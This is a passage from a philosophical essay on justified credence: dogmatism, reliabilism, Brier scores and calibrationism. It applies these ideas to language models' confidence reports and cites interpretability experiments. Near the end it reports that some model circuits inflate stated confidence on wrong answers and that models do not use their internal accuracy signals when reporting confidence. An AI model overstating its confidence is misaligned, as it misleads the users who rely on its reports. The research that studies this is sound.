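Berker argues that this brings Gupta closer to rationalism than he admits. If we can't exclude a view on the basis of experience, we presumably have to do it by reflection. Berker also finds a major gap in Gupta's explanation of how convergence turns a conditional entitlement into an unconditional one. Even if everyone who started from a reasonable view would end up believing in tables and trees, we would need a reason to think that the shared view was likely to be true. Finally, Berker objects that Gupta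 has not adequately explained how ordinary experience would lead people to the commonsense view. *Empiricism reformed* raises a related doubt about Gupta's use of convergence in his later book *Conscious Experience*. There Gupta rejects pluralism about scientific theories and ends up supporting scientific realism, which empiricists have traditionally opposed.

If Gupta is right that experience gives only conditional entitlements, then experience can't immediately justify the belief that a bean is red. But convergence alone doesn't show that he is right. A dogmatist can accept that Ann and Ben should respond differently to the same bean, and that their views will converge, while holding that a person with no opinion about the light needs no prior view to be justified in believing the bean is red. And if reflection justifies excluding certain views before we can learn anything from experience,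 that justification may be immediate.

### Defeat or dependence

The red bean example also shows why foundationalists and their opponents can each find support for their view in the same numbers. Suppose several people see the same bean and differ only in how likely they thought the light was to be red.

| Earlier credence that the light is red | Credence that the bean is red, after it looks red |
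|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

A dogmatist can start at the top of the table and say that the look supports 0.83 until suspicion about the light reduces it. His opponent can start at the bottom and say that the look supports nothing without some trust in the light. The numbers fit both descriptions, so they don't refute immediate justification. The two again disagree about someone like the third visitor to the factory, who has no evidence about the light and no row in the table. Any number we gave him would assume how much he should trust the light.

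The opponent has a better argument when background information adds support instead of removing it. Miller mentions a drug that makes colour perception especially reliable. Suppose the woman knows the light is normal, and then learns she has taken a drug that reduces the chance of a bean wrongly looking red from 0.05 to 0.01. Her credence that the bean is red should rise from 0.83 to 0.96. The bean looks the same as before, and she hasn't lost a reason for suspicion, so the increase seems to rest on what she has learned about her eyesight. The opponent can then ask why ordinary information about ordinary eyesight would not provide some of the original 0.83.

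A foundationalist can answer that a belief may have both immediate and inferential support. Perhaps the look of the bean gives the woman some justification by itself, and information about her eyes adds more. A small child has no such information but seems justified in believing what he sees, which still favours this answer. But this answer makes immediate justification less informative about credences. The look of the bean may be enough to justify the child's belief that it is red, but the differences between 0.63, 0.83 and 0.96 come entirely from facts about lights and eyes that he doesn't know.

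## What makes a stated probability justified

Unlike dogmatists, reliabilists have a way to justify the child's exact confidence that the bean is red. On their view, a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer knows nothing about the process. If the same idea works for credences, facts the child has never heard of could justify exactly how confident he is.

The idea needs some changes first, because a reliable process is one that tends to produce true beliefs, and a credence of 0.83 is neither true nor false. Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, gives the example of Aafira and Halim, who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira remembers that about nine in ten days like today were followed by a sunny one, while Halim just likes the sun. Her credence seems justified and his doesn't.

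### When a source of credences is reliable

Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, shows that a source of credences isn't reliable just because most of the propositions it favours are true. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in a city, and each morning a resident who knows this has a credence of 0.51 that it will rain that day. In a month when it rains every day, all the propositions she favours are true, but her credence is far too low.

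Tang objects to the idea that a reliable source gives credences that match objective probabilities. In Tang's example, Jack says things he knows to be true 60% of the time and things he knows to be false 40% of the time. Someone who knows only this about Jack should have a credence of 0.6 in each of his statements. But the objective probability of each statement in the example is either 1 or 0, so the credence never matches it. Quiz questions raise the same difficulty. Whether Oslo hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics was settled long ago, so the objective probability that it did is also either 1 or 0.

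In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn counts a process as perfectly reliable if 80% of the propositions to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true, 60% of those to which it gives 0.6 are true, and so on. He finds the idea in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who thought we should judge a habit of forming opinions by how closely the degree of belief it produces matches the proportion of cases in which it leads to the truth. Tang has argued elsewhere that Ramsey meant this to cover non-inferential beliefs as well as inferential ones.

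Dunn judges a process's reliability by the credences it would produce in nearby cases as well as those it actually produces. In his example, a crazy professor lies to the first student who visits him each day, tells the truth to the second, and keeps alternating. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything she has learned from him is true, but believing him is not a reliable method. Dunn's nearby cases keep lasting patterns fixed, such as the professor's alternation, and vary accidents, such as Jane's place in the queue. A program that prints "80% sure" after every answer is reliable in this sense only if it would go on getting about four in five right.

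### The forecaster who always says 20%

Even with nearby cases included, good calibration is easy to achieve. Tang describes a weather forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in her city and announces a 20% chance of rain every morning without looking at the latest data. She is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use her forecasts to decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Suppose a colleague does look at the data. Over 100 days, he gives an 80% chance of rain on 20 days, and it rains on 16 of them. He gives a 5% chance on the other 80 days, and it rains on four. He is perfectly calibrated too, and his forecasts are far more useful.

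The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, can distinguish the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of rain and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Squaring the error ensures that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she states the probability she believes. If she thinks rain is 70% likely, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying "70%" and 0.30 for saying "100%". Without squaring, she would expect 0.42 for "70%" and 0.30 for "100%", so she would do better by exaggerating.

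The score also splits into two parts. Take all the forecasts that state the same probability *b*, and let *r* be the proportion of them that come true. Their average score is

r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b² = (r − b)² + r(1 − r).

The term (r − b)² measures miscalibration and is zero when the stated probability equals the frequency. The term r(1 − r) doesn't depend on the number the forecaster stated. It is zero if all the forecasts in the group come true or none do, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half do. Its average over all the groups is what Dunn calls the refinement score, which is low when a forecaster distinguishes well between wet days and dry ones.

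| Forecasts over 100 days | Miscalibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every day | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 80% on 20 days, 5% on 80 days | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100% on the same 20 days, 0% on the other 80 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The forecaster in the last row is overconfident, and he is the only one of the three who is miscalibrated. He still scores much better than the woman who always says 20%, because he sorts the days as well as her colleague does.

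Dunn accepts that someone who always states the base rate can be perfectly reliable, and so can someone who has a credence of 0.5 in every proposition she considers, provided that she also considers its negation. He thinks she lacks informativeness, like someone who sees a tiger running towards him and believes only that either there is a tiger or there isn't. Dunn's own example compares two methods for diagnosing 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a break. The first method gives each patient a 70% chance of a break. The second also considers pain. It gives 90% to the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a break, and 50% to the other 50, 25 of whom have a break. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a refinement score of 0.21 and the second 0.17.

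This position is consistent, but it means that justification requires more than reliability in Dunn's sense. Dunn comes close to saying so himself when he suggests that a doctor who could use either method would be better justified in using the one that considers pain, because it takes in more evidence. Tang's complaint about the forecaster is similar. Her 20% may be justified when she knows only the base rate, but not once she has seen a storm approaching and ignored it.

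### Adding the evidence

Dunn argues that reliabilists would get the wrong results if they measured reliability by the whole Brier score, even though it penalises the forecaster for ignoring her data. Suppose 95% of blue patches in trees are blue jays, but only 70% of red patches are cardinals, because some are berries. A birdwatcher who responds to red patches with a credence of 0.7 in a cardinal has an average score of 0.21. One who responds to blue patches with a credence of 0.6 in a blue jay has a better score, 0.17, although 0.6 is much too low and 0.7 is exactly right. The first birdwatcher scores worse only because it is harder to predict whether a red patch is a cardinal than whether a blue patch is a blue jay.

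Tang's own proposal refers to evidence directly. He holds that a credence of *x* in a proposition is justified if and only if

1. the person bases it on some ground, such as an experience, given which the objective probability of the proposition is about *x*, and
2. she has no more inclusive ground given which that probability is noticeably different.

Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a frequency over similar hypothetical cases, so his account applies to Jack's statements and to quiz questions. The forecaster who ignores the storm fails the second condition. Zhao (2022) objects in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence* that Tang's account doesn't properly explain how justification comes in degrees.

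Pettigrew gives a counterexample to the second condition. Two people know that a die is fair, and on that basis each has a credence of 0.5 that it landed on an even number. The first then hears two separate facts, that the number is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1. The second hears that it is 2 or 3. They now have the same information, which makes an even number 50% likely. But the first person also has the ground "less than 4", which alone makes an even number only one-third likely. Tang's condition therefore counts the first person's credence as unjustified and the second's as justified.

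Pettigrew would drop the condition and distinguish two kinds of justification. A credence is doxastically justified if it fits the ground the person bases it on, while propositional justification depends on all her grounds. The forecaster's 20% is then doxastically justified even after she has seen the storm, though she has no propositional justification for it. This is odd because doxastic justification normally requires propositional justification.

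Pettigrew also thinks that Dunn and Tang don't explain why anyone should want justified credences. A credence could match many things, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who share it, so we need to know why matching a frequency of truth is good. His answer is that it makes credences more accurate. If a proposition has a probability of 0.8 given a person's ground, a credence of 0.8 has an expected Brier score (where lower is more accurate) of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for a credence of 0.9 and 0.20 for a credence of 0.6. Levinstein similarly argues in *Accuracy Uncomposed* that if calibration is valuable, a theory of accuracy should explain its value, not assume it.

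Pettigrew avoids the problem with the birds because he compares the accuracy of different credences on the same ground, rather than scores on different questions. A credence of 0.7 is the best response to a red patch, and 0.6 is a poor response to a blue one. On both his account and Tang's, the model's 80% confidence about Oslo is justified if its ground makes the answer about 80% likely to be right.

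### Which cases to count

Justifying "about 80% likely" still requires a class of cases. Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions about Olympic hosts, 80% of questions about the history of sport and 65% of questions about the 1950s. The question about Oslo belongs to all three classes, and each supports a different number. This is the reference-class problem. Reliabilists face a version of it, called the generality problem, because the process that produces any particular belief belongs to many types, some more reliable than others.

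In Tang's example, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809, and forms a credence of 0.9 that he was. Her source can be described as a human being, a teacher, a biology teacher talking about Darwin, or someone with a low voice, and each description puts her belief in a different class. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help, because Darwin's date of birth doesn't vary from case to case, so the frequency of true beliefs in that class would be either 1 or 0.

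Tang follows Alston in using Ida's psychology to determine which cases count. If the mechanism that produced her credence responds to whatever her biology teacher says about Darwin, in any tone of voice, then all such cases count. This assumes that a definite mechanism was at work, which Alston doesn't fully defend. Pettigrew borrows a solution from Comesaña, who thinks that any theory of doxastic justification has to say what a person bases a belief on. On this solution, the relevant process is the one that produces this credence in this proposition on this ground. Taken literally, that makes the class too narrow again. Oslo hosted the Games in every nearby case, so the only calibrated credence would be 1. To allow a justified credence of 0.8, Pettigrew needs to include similar propositions, as Tang does.

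Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes between requiring people to adopt a base rate as their own probability and permitting them to do so. The distinction is useful when several classes could supply the base rate. Someone who knew only the model's three success rates might be permitted, but not required, to use the 80%.

The choice of cases also affects what we can learn from poor calibration. In some studies, only 60% of the opinions that people hold with 80% confidence are true. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2023) asks when such results warrant the common conclusion that people are irrationally overconfident. Suppose a quiz-setter picks questions because their obvious answers are wrong. Contestants whose confidence is right for ordinary questions will look overconfident, but this does not make them unreasonable unless they had reason to expect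 trick questions.

### The same signal on easy and hard questions

Even a good internal signal doesn't determine what probability a model should state unless we also know how often its answers are right. Suppose some measurable quantity inside a language model is high for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The model answers 1,000 easy questions and gets 70% right, then answers 1,000 hard ones and gets 30% right.

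| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a high signal | 560 | 240 |
| Wrong answers with a high signal | 60 | 140 |
| Right answers with a low signal | 140 | 60 |
| Wrong answers with a low signal | 240 | 560 |
| Proportion right when the signal is high | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Proportion right when the signal is low | 0.37 | 0.10 |

A high signal is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so it quadruples the odds that an answer is right in either set. The odds rise from 7:3 to 28:3 on the easy questions and from 3:7 to 12:7 on the hard ones.

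If the model learned its numbers on the easy questions, it will report 90% or 37% on the hard ones too. It will discriminate between right and wrong answers as well as before, with a refinement score of 0.143, but miscalibration will raise its Brier score to 0.216. A model that ignored the signal and always reported 30% would score slightly better, at 0.21.

It is tempting to conclude that a high signal could immediately justify the answer "Oslo" but not the number "90%". The argument would run:

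1. The signal is the same on both sets of questions.
2. It warrants 0.90 on one set and 0.63 on the other.
3. So the justification for the number depends partly on the base rate, the proportion of answers that are right overall.
4. So that justification rests on justification for some proposition about the base rate, and is not immediate.

A reliabilist will reject the last step, because the base rate can matter as a fact about the environment even if the model has no reason to believe it. Suppose the model has always faced questions like the easy ones, and training has adjusted its reports so that it reports 90% when the signal is high. Similarly, the birdwatcher's credence of 0.7 in response to red patches suits the local number of berries, though he may never have thought about berries. Training on the hard questions would have produced a report of 63%, so the base rate helps to explain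 the model's number, but nothing in the model has to represent that rate. On this view, the number can be justified without resting on any other proposition, which would make it immediately justified.

Dogmatists can't easily say the same, because they usually hold that people with the same experiences have the same justification. If two people are in the same mental state but face different sets of questions, 0.90 is justified for both or neither. A dogmatist could say that the state justifies some vague amount of confidence, or that it supports a default number until the person learns how hard the questions are. But the second reply would have to include an explanation of why that number is the right default. It is much harder for a dogmatist to avoid the conclusion that the number is inferential.

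The other half of the conclusion, that the signal could immediately justify the answer itself, is also open to question. If only 5% of the model's answers were right, a high signal would raise the probability of a right answer only to 0.17. A high signal makes an answer more likely right than wrong only when the base rate is above 20%. So whether there is good reason to accept "Oslo" at all can also depend on the base rate. At most, the signal by itself supports more confidence than one would have without it.

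The reliabilist's answer also has limits. Suppose the trained model is now given the hard questions and still reports 90% confidence. Whether its process is still reliable depends on whether the hard questions are a passing accident or a lasting change, and Dunn admits that the idea of an accidental pattern is vague. If a user tells the model that only 30% of its answers to such questions are right, it has a defeater for its usual number. To move to 63% for the right reason, it has to use what the user said, which makes the new number inferential. Anyone who thinks that Norman the clairvoyant is unjustified will also doubt that the trained model was ever justified, since it had no more access to its record than he had to his.

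### Treating oneself as a thermometer

People often know something about their own record, and White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks how they should use it. I treat you as a thermometer when I use your beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts, and White asks whether I should treat my own beliefs the same way. (Sellars also compared people with thermometers, but to ask whether a reliable response is enough for knowledge.) If I should treat my own beliefs this way, then when we disagree it seems that I can't reasonably trust my view over yours unless I already had reason to think I was more likely to be right. White uses considerations about probability to suggest that our position might not be as bad as this sounds.

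The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes the more general view that our confidence in a proposition should match our expected reliability, as if we were measuring instruments. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) calls this view "calibrationism" and illustrates it with a pilot flying to Hawaii who works out that he has enough fuel. Ground control then warns him that he may be short of oxygen, and that people at his altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think his credence that he has enough fuel should now be 0.5, even if his calculation was correct.

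To get this result, calibrationists also need to say that the pilot must estimate his reliability without relying on this calculation. Otherwise an overconfident pilot could argue that he has enough fuel, that he concluded he has enough, and that he therefore got it right this time. He would be making Roxanne's mistake of checking her gauge against beliefs she had copied from it.

Schoenfield's main objection is that calibrationism makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose a woman with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Leaving this reasoning aside, her expected reliability is high, so under calibrationism she should be confident of tails, although her evidence does not support that at all. Like the forecaster who always says 20%, she uses a general success rate and ignores what her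 evidence shows about this case.

Calibrationists might apply the rule only to people with positive evidence of their reliability. Schoenfield replies that most of us, including the woman with the coin, have plenty of such evidence. Calibrationists might also say that matching one's expected reliability is necessary for a rational credence but not sufficient. But then the woman may have no rational option, because a high credence in tails goes against her evidence about the coin and any other credence breaks the rule.

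On another version of calibrationism, people's confidence in the conclusion their evidence really supports should equal their expected reliability, even if they have reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose the warning had given the pilot a 60% chance of being right, and that he had misread evidence showing that he was short of fuel. He should then be 60% confident that he is short of fuel, although he has just concluded that he has enough. Schoenfield thinks this version has puzzling consequences and that nothing motivates it. It would also be hard to follow, because a pilot who has misread his evidence can't tell what it supports.

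Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that the view relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of neglecting how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. The pilot's case shows how this could happen. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 pilots in his position have enough fuel, and that 60% of those with enough and 60% of those without reach the right conclusion. Then 570 of the pilots who have enough conclude that they do, and so do 20 of those who don't. A pilot who concludes that he has enough is therefore right about 97% of the time. Of the 410 who conclude that they are short of fuel, only 30 are right, or about 7%. A credence of 0.6 would be badly wrong for a pilot who reached either conclusion, although 60% of all the pilots are right.

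A calibrationist can answer that "expected reliability" should mean the probability that *this* conclusion is correct, given everything the pilot knows apart from the calculation. Schoenfield's definition allows this reading, which gives the correct 97%. But the calibrationist can then no longer take the pilot's credence directly from a general success rate.

The same is true of the model's signal. If we treat a high signal as the verdict "right" and a low one as "wrong", the verdict is correct 80% of the time whether the questions are easy or hard. A confidence report based only on this accuracy might be 80% whenever the signal was high. That would be too low for the easy questions, where 90% of answers with a high signal are right, and too high for the hard ones, where 63% are. Calculating either figure from the signal's accuracy also requires knowing how often the model answers such questions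 correctly.

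## What language models' confidence reports are based on

Researchers have found quantities inside language models that differ between right and wrong answers, and have begun to trace which of these affect the confidence a model states. A foundationalist might say that such a quantity can justify a report without support from any other belief. But a quantity inside a thermometer also affects its reading, and a thermometer has no states of confidence, so we first have to ask whether a language model has them.

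### Do models have credences?

Researchers who test language models often write that a model is, say, 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the researchers usually mean this literally. They attribute to models confidence in claims about the world, as well as probabilities for the next word. Many also say they want models to be honest about their own states, which suggests they mean more than that a model can be made to produce useful numbers. A model that merely imitated a well-calibrated person would produce useful numbers without being honest in that sense.

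Whether these literal statements are true is a harder question. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to explain behaviour. A model can have credences only if the same kind of mental state can exist in a computer as in a brain. The simplest way to allow this is to say that a state is a credence because of its computational role. Someone can accept this about credences and still deny that models have conscious experiences.

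Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports as evidence that they have credences, or degrees of confidence, because models learn to imitate what people write about their confidence. They find it more promising to argue that credences would explain what models can do. A model that finds its way around a simulated building by typing commands, and then describes the layout, may have credences about where things are, or it may be relying on statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity as it processes a sentence to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence is true. This suggests that the model contains information about truth, but not necessarily in the form of belief, since the same prediction would work if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences. Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences,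 but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Some critics think that a system trained only to predict words cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people nevertheless keep track of many truths. A model might keep track of truths because this helps it to predict text. They propose four tests for whether a state inside a model is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

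- Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the state should mostly match the facts.
- Coherence: it should fit together across a sentence, its negation and its paraphrases.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects.
- Use: the model should draw on it, in the way it would draw on a belief, when producing its output.

A state can pass one of these tests and fail another. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein found that its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The classifier had apparently learned to detect something correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

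These tests are for belief, whether or not it is justified. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's states to be reasonable rather than accurate, since someone could train a model only on falsehoods, much as the demon deceives his victim. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and explains more of a model's success. A model that formed sensible opinions from deceptive text could therefore fail their first test, accuracy, even though many philosophers would say its opinions were justified.

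If models have credences but no experiences, they have no immediate justification on Fumerton's account, which requires conscious awareness of a fact and of its fit with a thought. Pryor's dogmatism would not apply to them either, nor would phenomenal conservatism if seemings are experiences. Reliabilism could still apply, since it requires only a reliable process and the absence of defeaters. Those who hold that justification depends on theory face a similar difficulty, because a model can have justification for a theory about its own reliability only if it is the kind of thing that can have justification. Experiments on how models produce their reports therefore bear most directly on reliabilism, and they do not test whether models have experiences.

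### Four ways of measuring confidence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If someone asks it whether Oslo hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics, the probability it gives to "Yes" is an obvious measure of its confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used measures of this kind. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) cites that paper among the evidence that token probabilities are well calibrated for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

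It is less clear how to turn token probabilities into a credence. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50 and other ways of agreeing, such as "sure", a total of 0.10. "No" and its equivalents get 0.20, "probably" gets 0.12, and irrelevant words get the remaining 0.08. The credence would be 0.50 if we count only "Yes", 0.60 if we count every way of agreeing, and 0.75 if we divide that 0.60 by the 0.80 that went to agreeing and disagreeing. Keeling and Street reject all three methods because even the last ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question. They add that rewording a question can change the probabilities even when the proposition stays the same.

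These objections count against identifying a token probability with a credence. They matter less to a reliabilist, who can treat the probability as the ground of a credence, just as the look of a bean can ground a credence without being one.

For longer answers, we can multiply the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. An answer of five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each then has a probability of about 0.59. But this is the probability of that exact wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer in different tokens. If a model splits its probability between them, each wording gets a lower probability, even if the two together get nearly all of it.

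A second measure avoids this by asking the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If the model names Oslo in 95 runs out of 100, we might infer that it is about 95% confident. But the result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the output is. The model gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ, and at temperature *T* the token's probability is

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / (exp(x₁/T) + … + exp(xₙ/T)).

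Suppose Oslo and Helsinki are the only candidates, and the model names Oslo 80% of the time at a temperature of 1. It will name Oslo 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2, although its information about the Olympics is the same. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which is typical in training, and sampling from all the tokens. Even then, they think nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should show how confident the model is in it.

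Agreement among samples is also limited as evidence that the answer is right, because every sample comes from the same model and the same stored information, whereas the witnesses who agreed on Oslo made their mistakes independently. In Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a small model, Gemma 3 4B, answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. It was right all ten times on 963 questions and wrong all ten times on 729, so asking again seldom corrected a mistake. Liang and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a maths question on which a very small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, although its internal activity resembled that of an uncertain model.

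A third measure uses that activity directly. A model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and after each layer its state at that token is a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers train a separate, usually simple, program called a probe on these numbers. They collect activations from many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Probes can find information that does not appear in the output. However, a successful probe shows only that someone who already knew which answers were right could learn to read the model's state, not that the model reads it.

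The fourth measure is the number the model outputs when someone asks how confident it is. The model samples this number randomly, as it does all its text, so it may output 75% one time and 90% the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a credence, but they allow that a cluster of reports around one value might indicate it. People's reports vary too, so this seems a reason to collect several reports rather than ignore them.

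Cacioli compared three of these measures on 1,000 further trivia questions, of which Gemma answered 57% correctly. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a measure no better than guessing gets 0.5.

| Measure | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
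| Probe on the last layer | 0.805 |

The model stated a confidence at or near the maximum in 97.7% of cases, so its reports could hardly distinguish one answer from another. Cacioli also gives a figure of 0.999 for repeated sampling, but that figure is based on how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key, and not on how well the samples agreed. The comparison comes from one small model, and larger models may do better.

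### Do the measures agree with each other?

A report can match a model's internal confidence without matching the facts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls a match with internal confidence "faithful calibration". To measure it, researchers score how decisive each statement in a reply sounds, find the gap between that score and the model's internal confidence in the statement, and average the gaps. The faithfulness score is 1 minus this average. For example, if two statements score 0.9 and 0.8 for decisiveness and the model's internal confidence in them is 0.7 and 0.4, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.4 and the faithfulness score is 0.7. A perfectly faithful reply scores 1, and we would expect a score of 0.5 if decisiveness were unrelated to internal confidence.

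If a model's internal confidence is 80% and it reports 80%, the report is faithful even if the model is right only half the time. But the faithfulness score depends on which internal measure counts as the model's actual confidence, and different measures often give different values.

An early comparison, *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024), found a fairly low correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities. For one GPT model, the two were clearly positively correlated on one set of questions and almost unrelated on another.

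Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, found even less connection in translation, with little or no correlation between models' reported confidence and their token probabilities. They used translations from English into five languages by two models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, in which human annotators had marked the errors, and asked each model in five different ways which words or tokens it was confident about. The models' replies and their token probabilities both detected errors better than chance, though not well, and neither was consistently better.

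A language model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can both be informative and still be unrelated, if each helps identify errors that the other misses. This is likely in translation. A model choosing between two good synonyms gives each a fairly low probability, but it should say yes if asked whether the word it chose is correct. A mismatch between the two measures may arise because they measure different things, so it doesn't show that the stated confidence is baseless.

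The models in the translation study also weren't told that they were judging their own work. They could have assessed the words as an outside reviewer would, by comparing the translation with the original. Such an assessment may be well justified, but it is based on evidence about the text, not on the model's state while translating.

### Tracing the stated number

To find out what a model's confidence report is based on, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the reported number changes. Correlations can't show this, because a model might contain an excellent signal that has no effect on the number.

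In experiments mainly on Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues showed the model a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence on a verbal scale. The model might evaluate the answer only at the end of the request, or it might already have done so at the line break. Information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing the model computes at the line break can depend on the request.

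In one experiment, researchers took the average difference between the model's activations in high-confidence and low-confidence trials and added it to the activations in new trials, a technique called steering. Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the request worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This is what we would expect if the model evaluates the answer at the line break and retrieves that evaluation when it gives the rating.

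The researchers then swapped activations between trials. When they moved the activations at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Both effects were larger than the disturbance caused by swapping activations between trials with similar confidence, so the activations at the line break seem to carry information about confidence, not just about the content of the answer.

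Finally, the researchers cut connections between tokens, using a shorter request for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the last token from drawing on the line break changed the rating in up to about 21% of trials, compared with about 10% when they cut a control connection. Preventing it from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than cutting the control connection. With the original, longer request, cutting the connection to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens. The line break is therefore probably one of several routes by which this information reaches the last token.

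The ratings also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, didn't affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from generating it. They found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

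A separate evaluation is not necessarily better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's ratings were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 75% for its average token probability. The activations at the line break may contain more of the information that determines the rating, but no more information about whether the answer is right.

Kumaran and colleagues could put the model's earlier answer into the prompt because a model's activations depend only on the text so far. The activations would have been the same if a person had typed that answer in the same place. The model in this experiment therefore evaluates the answer "Oslo" using what it has stored, without special access to the fact that it produced the answer itself. A quiz contestant, by contrast, may remember whether "Oslo" came to her at once or only after a struggle.

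An evaluation that happens before anyone asks for it can still be inferential, like the driver's thought that she is out of gas, so its timing doesn't show that the model's confidence is immediately justified. The experiments locate the evaluation but don't show what information it uses. If the evaluation of "Oslo" draws on stored information about Norway, Helsinki and other Games, and if that information amounts to beliefs, a reliabilist will count the confidence as justified only if those beliefs are justified too.

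According to Cacioli, a 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues identifies circuits (connected components of a model) that inflate stated confidence on wrong answers. If so, part of the reported confidence has a bad source, like the novice prospector's wish. A user who knew this would have an undercutting defeater for high reports.

### Confidence in an answer or in a kind of question

A model could also produce a sensible number without evaluating its answer, by relying on the kind of question. It might report high confidence on questions about Olympic hosts because they are easy, or low confidence on long algebra problems because they are hard.

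Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They had a model try each question 50 times to measure how often it succeeded. They then trained a probe to predict this success rate from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80.

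A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain good information about their own accuracy but don't use it when stating their confidence.

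The angle alone is weak evidence for this. If two numbers inside a model always rise and fall together, probes that each read only one of them will use perpendicular directions but always agree. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. This makes it less likely that they missed a shared direction, but readings along perpendicular sets can also vary together. The models' poor calibration is better evidence that their reports don't make full use of the signal.

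Since the probe reads the model before it has answered, it can't be detecting anything about a particular answer. It may be detecting how difficult the question is. That would still be useful, but it would be a different kind of support, because the fact that the model usually gets similar questions right supports any answer it might give, whether "Oslo" or "Helsinki".

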